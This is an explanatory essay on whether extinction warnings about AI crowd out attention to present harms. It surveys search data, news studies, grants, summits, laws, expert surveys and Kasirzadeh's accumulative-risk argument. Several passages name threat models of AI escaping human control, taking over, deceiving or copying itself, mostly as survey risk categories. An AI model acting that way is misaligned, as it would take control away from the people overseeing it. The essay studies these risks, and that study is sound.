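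People's answers to polls about AI are also a poor guide to how much they otherwise think about it. In June 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Of those surveyed, 57% said they were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Yet they ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. That may have changed by October 2026, when Ortutay and Sanders described loss of human control as an increasingly pressing concern and reported that data centres had become prominent in major election races.

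## Search interest, grants and government agendas since 2023

In December 2023 Erich Grunewald looked for evidence that warnings about extinction from AI were drawing attention and money away from present harms. Both sides of the debate had been making confident claims about this, almost always without data. He examined government policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of people who campaign on present harms, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. Grunewald disclosed that his work in AI governance put him closer to the people who worry about extinction. He considered each of the five kinds of evidence weak, but concluded that together they gave some reason to think the warnings had not yet reduced the attention or money going to present harms.

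### Searches and followers

Google searches about extinction from AI rose sharply in spring 2023. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright rose too, but that proves little, because ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI. Grunewald used a simple causal model to separate the two influences. In the model, general interest in AI affects both how often people search for extinction risk and how often they search for another topic, such as algorithmic bias. Interest in extinction risk can also affect interest in the other topic directly. Written as an equation, this is roughly

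*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *cG* + *e*

where *Y* is interest in the other topic, *X* is interest in extinction risk, *G* is general interest in AI, *a* is a constant and *e* stands for everything else. The number that matters is *b*. It comes from comparing times when general interest in AI was the same but interest in extinction risk differed.

The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much each kind of search usually varies. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. The table gives five of the 14 topics. The second column shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about extinction risk. The last column shows how searches for the topic changed between the months just after ChatGPT's release and the period after the warnings.

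| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | 95% interval | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

For ten of the 14 topics the interval includes zero, so the model doesn't show whether the extinction warnings had any effect. Grunewald found that interest in present harms did not fall because of the warnings, with copyright as the one possible exception, but the interval for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero. Searches for "AI ethics" still rose by a full standard deviation, as the last column shows, but the model implies that they would have risen a little more without the warnings. Searches for Bender, the linguist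 who helped write the reply to the 2023 pause letter, dipped slightly, and the model implies that they would otherwise have fallen further.

This all assumes that nothing in *e* also affects *X*. If a Senate hearing covers both extinction and copyright, for example, people may search for both afterwards. Unless general searches for AI rise enough to account for this, it will look as if one interest caused the other. Confounding can also create the appearance of displacement. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out on 30 May, shortly before many students went on holiday and stopped looking up "AI ethics" for essays. Grunewald acknowledged that the model was not accurate and that such confounders probably existed. He also noted that copyright is an especially poor test, because people search for it for many reasons unconnected with AI.

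Campaigners on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. Bender, Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around that time. One likely reason is that journalists reporting a warning look for someone who disagrees with it. But a person who follows Bender for her attacks on extinction talk is following the dispute, and may learn little about present harms such as wrongful arrests.

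### Types of risk in the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines the AI harms mentioned in English-language newspaper articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise every harm each article mentioned and sort the harms into types, so an article could count towards several types. They found 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one harm.

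| Type of risk | Typical subjects | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception, weaker journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, harassment, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
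| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% |

Extinction was therefore a minor theme even in a period that included both statements of 2023. But the gap between extinction and present harms is smaller than it appears in the table, because the societal category includes predictions, such as AI replacing workers or creating financial products too complex for anyone to understand. GPT-4o's sorting was also rough. It scored 0.60 on a sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, where 1 would mean that it found every case and made no false matches. Allaham and colleagues kept only the six types for which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls, so much of the subscription press is missing.

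The bigger limitation for the displacement critique is that the table's figures combine nearly three years, so a critic could accept them all and still suspect that discrimination's share fell after May 2023.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and examines political differences in more detail. In the United States, 36.1% of the articles from right-wing outlets that mentioned AI harms concerned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-wing outlets. The two groups reported different kinds of bias, so the higher right-wing figure doesn't necessarily show greater concern about the same present harm. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's image generator had shown the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing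 outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match when she was eight months pregnant. Readers of both groups were told that AI is biased, but they would probably support opposite remedies.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, found that their coverage emphasised AI's everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures.

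Databases of AI incidents track changes over time better, though they also depend on the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. The OECD notes that such incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. However, most AI news is about neither incidents nor extinction, so growing coverage of product launches and share prices could account for the whole fall.

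Present harms also compete with one another for media coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incidents into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining a larger share of coverage while others are losing share. Time reports a similar shift in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and abuses. Reports of discrimination and misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. If wrongful arrests are getting less news coverage, deepfake fraud may be taking their place. The fall in discrimination reports may also have little to do with how often people suffer discrimination, because journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those stories to the database.

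Richards and colleagues also worried that talk of extinction would distract people from problems outside AI, such as climate change. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI appeared in about 10% of stories between January 2025 and June 2026 and climate change in about 2%. If extinction makes up only a small part of AI coverage, as it did up to 2024, talk of extinction can't explain much of that gap.

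### Grants

Grunewald found no sign in 2023 that organisations working on present harms were having trouble raising money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's campaign against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings about AI risk, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Grunewald claimed only that the worst and quickest kind of displacement had not happened.

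The sums have since grown considerably. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced a five-year, $500 million programme to give people more say over AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the programme's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security, the last of which includes automated decisions about credit. Much of the money will pass through the foundations' own programmes, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they would have spent anyway. The shared fund has started more slowly. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million for a first group of organisations in May and $10 million for a later open call.

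Grants for work on catastrophic risk have grown much faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed slightly more than in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 11 funders, whose totals add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

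Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. It also puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving on AI safety in 2025 at $35 million, whereas *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) shows that about $29 million of the fund's $34 million went to AI. Such errors are small compared with the gap. If one sets Humanity AI's $100 million a year against the bulletin's totals, its share of the combined money falls from about 15% in 2025 to about 5% in 2026, though the amount stays the same. (Trade unions, universities and governments also pay for work on present harms, and nobody seems to have added up what they spend.)

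Whether this is displacement depends on what the donors would otherwise have done. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who were supporting work on catastrophic risk well before 2023. Their foundation's record suggests that if they had never worried about AI, they would have spent more on global health or farm animals, rather than on campaigns against facial recognition. The foundation is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals this year.

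People are harder to replace than money, and Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. A computer scientist who might have studied biased hiring software could instead take a better-paid job testing models for dangerous abilities. Funding data would not show this shift, because the budget for work on bias would stay the same.

Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism is also inconclusive. People sometimes argue that it is unreasonable to complain that AI risk distracts from present harms, since nobody complains that climate change distracts from older environmental problems. Grunewald thought that perhaps somebody should, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths. But Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, did not regard climate change as a distraction, because rich countries took it up after they had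 got air pollution under control and poor countries had never forgotten about air pollution.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Government summit agendas are the hardest test for anyone who denies that attention to future AI risks displaces attention to present harms, because governments choose the topics publicly and have a fixed amount of time to discuss them. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Delegates discussed risks at four roundtables, on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. Only the last concerned subjects such as bias, crime and disrupted elections.

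The UK government chose this balance deliberately. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) explained that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were important but best dealt with by national governments and existing international processes. Grunewald found this fairly reasonable, because an international conference on the environment would also choose climate change over litter. He still counted the summit as some evidence that concern about extinction was crowding out other concerns.

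The government's reason has a weakness, because some countries at Bletchley belonged to none of the forums it mentioned, which were the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7 group of rich democracies. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine such countries, among them Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Workers in Kenya had labelled violent text for OpenAI, but the summit Kenya attended mostly left labour conditions aside, and Kenya was not a member of the forums that were supposed to handle them.

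The summit discussions were less apocalyptic than the agenda suggests. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule out a future one. The roundtable on society described AI's known risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The chair's closing statement nevertheless called misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability, the subjects of the other three roundtables, particularly pressing.

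The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of extreme risks taking up most of a fixed amount of official time. But Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in June 2023, after that spring's warnings. Without those warnings, there would most likely have been no summit, and therefore no roundtable on present harms, the only one it held on them.

Later summits gave safety less prominence. At Seoul in May 2024, governments put innovation and inclusivity beside safety in their declaration, although 16 companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and organised it around public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI there. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had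 come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. The Indian government held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes.

Extinction risk had therefore lost its dominant place at the summits within about 15 months. Present harms gained only part of the attention it lost, and both kinds of risk had to share the agenda with investment and growth. Paris and New Delhi gave far more room to work and inclusion than Bletchley had, but "inclusion" often meant helping poorer countries get computing power and use AI. That shares the benefits of AI but does little for people already harmed by faulty systems.

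### The British institute's change of name

In February 2024 a committee of Britain's House of Lords reported on large language models. It called fears of existential risk exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought such a risk would almost certainly not arise within three years and was very unlikely within ten. It said the government had adopted too narrow a view of AI safety, and it was worried about cyberattacks, child abuse images and AI companies' unpaid use of copyrighted work. It also feared that Britain would miss the economic opportunity. Ministers proved readier to act on the case for growth than on the warning about distraction.

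Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and child abuse.

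This comes close to what the critics of 2023 predicted, since the institute stopped working on bias but still works on catastrophic risks. However, the change also gave more attention to some present harms, because fraud and child abuse images are among the most common abuses of AI. The timing also suggests that fear of extinction did not drive the change, since that fear was strongest in 2023, when the remit included bias. By 2025 a new government was preoccupied with growth, and an American administration hostile to work on bias had just taken office. In June 2025 that administration renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

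The extinction warnings contributed to the removal of work on bias. They had helped to create institutes staffed mostly by experts in testing the most advanced models, so the bias work was the easiest part to remove when ministers wanted a narrower remit.

### Laws on both kinds of risk

If concern about extinction displaces present harms in legislation, lawmakers should be adding rules on catastrophic risk at the expense of rules on present harms. Grunewald's best evidence against such displacement was President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government, and it also addressed bias, privacy, fraud and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, electoral interference and workers' rights, but these are weaker evidence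 because bills are easy to introduce.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, ending its rules on both discrimination and catastrophic risk. His replacement order called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk, while asking officials to test advanced models for dangers to national security. Here too, discrimination lost more government attention than catastrophic risk did. The newspaper counts suggest that right-wing opposition to bias correction explains this better than talk of extinction does, since by 2024 right-wing outlets were already describing efforts to correct bias as a way to make AI "woke".

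The government did more about present harms that did not divide the parties. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It gave online platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

American states have passed laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Colorado adopted a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024. That September Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks that most large AI companies had opposed. He objected partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. In the same month he signed several bills on deepfakes. A year later he signed two bills that legislators had passed in a single session. SB 53 requires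 large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

The two kinds of law still protect people unequally. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so an arrest like Robert Williams's would not count. Time notes that both SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require companies to report only the most serious incidents, so regulators don't hear about most of the harm in the news through these laws.

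Opponents of the state laws on discrimination that failed or stalled mostly objected to their effects on business. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed one in March 2025 because he said it would discourage investment and job creation. Colorado's legislators postponed theirs from February to June 2026 after companies complained about the cost of complying. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name, but he asked that any national standard from Congress leave state child safety laws in place.

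The European Union comes closest to the pattern the critics describe. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act dealt almost entirely with present uses such as hiring, lending and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators kept these rules and added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The code of practice for those models covers loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the rules for high-risk uses were due a year later. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, while leaving the duties on the most powerful models in place.

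The Commission's reasons were that the technical standards were late and that European companies faced too much regulation. In February 2025 it had already withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Neither decision required a belief that AI could cause human extinction. The duties for models with systemic risk fall on a handful of very large companies, most of them American, while the rules on hiring and lending apply to thousands of European businesses that can complain to their members of parliament. This simpler difference may explain why the duties for models with systemic risk survived the pressure better.

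## What AI experts put first

Governments that write such rules take advice from people who study AI. If talk of extinction had changed these experts' priorities, it could affect laws and research even while most headlines were about something else. Surveys can show what experts say they worry about, and publication records can show what they work on.

### The Delphi study of 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons given, with names removed, and experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and reading others' reasons helps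 anyone who has misunderstood a question. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

The organisers invited 826 people, found through conferences, publications, referrals and participants' suggestions, and 163 of them took part. The remaining participants came through a public form or professional networks. All participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

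The 24 risks came from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take cost-effective precautions. Each expert also chose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns.

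| Risk | Share of experts who made it a top concern | Mean severity out of 5, without new precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 3.49 |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 3.47 |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | outside the top five |
| Loss of consensus reality (people no longer share basic facts) | 21.6% | outside the top five |
| Dangerous capabilities (such as deception, weapons design or self-copying) | 21.6% | 3.49 |
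| Competitive dynamics (races that lead to unsafe AI) | outside the top five | 3.49 |
| False information, spread unintentionally | outside the top five | 3.44 |

The experts did not agree on a top concern. Nearly three-quarters of them left the leading risk out of their three picks. Its share was just over twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked at random. The shares also depend on how the catalogue groups the risks. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and a single category covering both might well have come first.

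The severity ratings differ from the top concerns partly because different people gave them. Only experts on a particular risk rated its severity, between 34 and 163 people for each, while everyone could choose any risk as a top concern. The largest gap Saeri and colleagues point out is for relying too much on AI, which ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth in severity. They suggest that experts may have weighed things the severity scale doesn't capture. That seems likely, because the scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but has no category for emotional dependence or lost skills.

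The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. This is a weaker claim than the extinction warnings, because "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it when they found that some risks already cost more than that every year.

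### What the spread of concerns implies

AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes was in neither of these experts' top five lists, although one would expect it to be their top concern if singularity stories had shaped their priorities. Experts on the subject still gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions and 9% with them. "Dangerous capabilities" is closer to the stories, since it includes AI that copies itself or helps to develop better AI, but it also covers people who misuse those abilities.

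The results don't fit the priorities of critics who focus on present harms much better. Discrimination was in neither top five, although 37% of the panel claimed expertise in it. The leading concerns are mostly about people using AI to attack, deceive or dominate other people. Several of these harms already occur and could become far worse. One expert who chose weapons and cyberattacks cited phishing and cloned voices as the reason, which the catalogue classifies as fraud.

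The study's design probably made extinction less prominent. Someone who fears superintelligence in 2040 could reasonably leave it off a five-year list. The scale also put extinction at the same level as a million deaths, so it gave no extra weight to the outcome that Bostrom thought mattered most.

The way the panel was recruited further limits what the study can show. Its members work on the harms of AI, so their answers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried. Participants who suggest colleagues also tend to suggest people they already talk to. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only 4% of those who gave an employer worked at a leading AI company. The study is good evidence that a large group of specialists has not made runaway AI its overriding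 concern, but it can't show how common that is among all experts or whether these people worried more about discrimination before 2023.

Experts who don't overemphasise extinction themselves may still think it has distracted others. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars from computing, social science, literature and other fields in the summer of 2020. The scholars described the usual stories about AI as polarised between hopeful ones, in which it solves every problem or works like magic, and frightening ones, in which it takes over the world or threatens people's livelihoods and safety. They thought such stories distract and mislead the public, and wanted more stories about everyday uses, health, the environment and social justice.

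Many scholars held this opinion well before the warnings of 2023, so it did not begin as a reaction to them. But the interviews are evidence only of what scholars believed, and Chubb and colleagues say they did not study the stories themselves. The interviewers also asked which stories were missing, which invites people to say that the familiar ones leave something out. When Hoes and Gilardi later tested readers directly, they found no consistent sign of the distraction these scholars described.

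### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. More than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Like the American public in 2026, many researchers seem to worry about both kinds of danger.

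Kestin and Soares report how 1,321 of the researchers answered one version of the extinction question. The median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. The self-selected Harvard audience gave a mean of 50.5%, though its question differed slightly and AI had improved a great deal since 2023.

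The researchers were also divided over the intelligence explosion. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for it was broadly correct. Yet they gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty. Many researchers evidently find the argument plausible but don't expect an explosion soon after AI reaches human level.

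Their estimates are sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, objected to the wording of the extinction question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined to take part because many questions assumed what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 people invited responded. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but worried and unworried people within each group may still have responded at different rates.

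O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the loudest voices in the debate were representative. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3% named existential risk. The blog's headline overstates this result, because the 3% excludes researchers who worry about extinction but worry more about something else. Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers behind the survey, is a critic of extinction warnings whom Ball quoted, but the question was open and suggested no answer, so it is hard to see how his views could have influenced the responses.

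The 3% and the 5% are compatible, since the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability. But a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than any harm AI does now, so researchers who took their own estimates literally would probably name extinction much more often. Perhaps they don't fully believe the number they give when asked. Or perhaps people worry most about harms that are near and almost certain, whatever the expected number of deaths.

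Both surveys predate most of the progress described earlier, as the researchers in the larger one answered in summer 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round of the Grace survey in 2024 and says the results are "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the extinction question to 241 language models, but still had to compare their responses with answers from 2023. The models' responses can't replace a new survey, because the models learned from what people had written on the subject.

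### Safety and ethics as separate fields

AI safety and AI ethics research overlap in subject matter but have largely different authors. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Among people who had written at least two of the papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

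Roytburg and Miller call the structure "deeply insular", but some of their own figures suggest it is less insular than that. More than half of these authors (2,328 of 4,564) had matched keywords from both fields. A single keyword could be enough for a match, so this may not mean much, but it makes the boundary between the fields less clear than the headline figure suggests.

Roytburg and Miller also say that the link between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors appear on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join safety to ethics. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few prolific people are connected to almost everyone. A better sign of separation is the real but moderate gap in how many pairs with one author from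 each field are within five steps of each other, which is 16.9% with the actual labels and 21.5% with random ones.

They suggest that the separation stems partly from the distraction argument and partly from engineers' complaint that calls for justice are hard to turn into software, but they tested neither explanation. Differences in training could produce a similar pattern, and nobody can tell whether the separation is unusual without comparing it with other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language research. They also did not study citations, which they considered too noisy, so researchers in the two fields may read each other's work more than they write together.

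Silva and Oduro provide the best available counts of growth. Between 2020 and 2025, ethics papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0% of all the papers they counted, so ethics grew faster than AI research as a whole. Safety papers grew even faster, and ethics fell from 90% to 49% of safety and ethics papers combined.

This makes it unlikely that safety research grew mainly by shrinking ethics research, but ethics might have grown even faster without competition from better-funded safety work. A study could test this by tracking individual authors and counting how many switched fields in each direction. Roytburg and Miller have the names and dates for such a study, but their network combines all six years.

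### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the division between the two fields rests partly on a mistake. People usually imagine an existential catastrophe as what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive event, such as a superintelligence taking over, and put ordinary harms in another category. In a 2023 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh also describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

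Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it almost impossible to agree on facts, and criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens closely, and citizens no longer trust their governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and officials can't calm them because nobody believes what they say. AI systems in hospitals start to fail in conditions they weren't built for. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

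None of the earlier problems would have ended civilisation, and a healthier society might have survived the cyberattack. If problems like these could realistically weaken a society that much, people working on deepfakes or surveillance are also working on existential risk, and the two camps compete less for resources than they think. Several of the Delphi panel's top concerns, including power centralisation and loss of consensus reality, are problems of this kind.

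Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair the damage. If AI uses up 5 points of a society's resilience every year and people restore a quarter of whatever is missing, the loss levels off at 20 points, because a quarter of 20 is 5. If they restore only a twentieth, the loss climbs towards 100 points and passes 50 in the fourteenth year. Kasirzadeh's scenario is frightening mainly because AI also damages the means of repair, such as trust and shared facts. Nobody has measured either rate. Kasirzadeh accepts that the hypothesis needs testing with simulations and that the warning signs of a collapse are still unknown.

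One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years. The pandemic is therefore evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, as it must be for a catastrophe to be existential.

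The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it is closer to how the world works than a story about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. That is a fair description, but the hypothesis is difficult to test because almost any bad news could support it, and it gives little help in choosing which harms to tackle first.

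The idea of a slow existential catastrophe isn't entirely new. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) places Kasirzadeh's hypothesis beside the "whimpers" Bostrom described in 2002, in which evolution slowly erodes what people value. Kasirzadeh's contribution is to start from harms that AI ethicists already study. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies the hypothesis to jobs, arguing that less shared prosperity and poorer learning could polarise and eventually destabilise societies.

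Kasirzadeh says that some social risks have no existential implications, so not every present harm fits the argument. The scenario also relies heavily on cyberattacks and war, which people who fear extinction already take seriously. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams matters to the argument only for its small effect on trust in the police. An ethicist might reasonably object to having to present the arrest as a step towards the end of civilisation before anyone treats it as urgent.

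People who want AI safety to concentrate on a sudden takeover have a different reply, that the stakes are highest there. The paper on work answers that people are bad at estimating long-term catastrophic risks, but they are at least as bad at estimating a chain of events that ends in 2040. The reply is stronger now than it was in 2024, because some forecasters expect that AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, a sudden loss of control might come well before slower damage had time to accumulate. Kasirzadeh wants governments to prepare for both, with central control over the most advanced AI and separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. Governments would still have to decide how much to spend on each.
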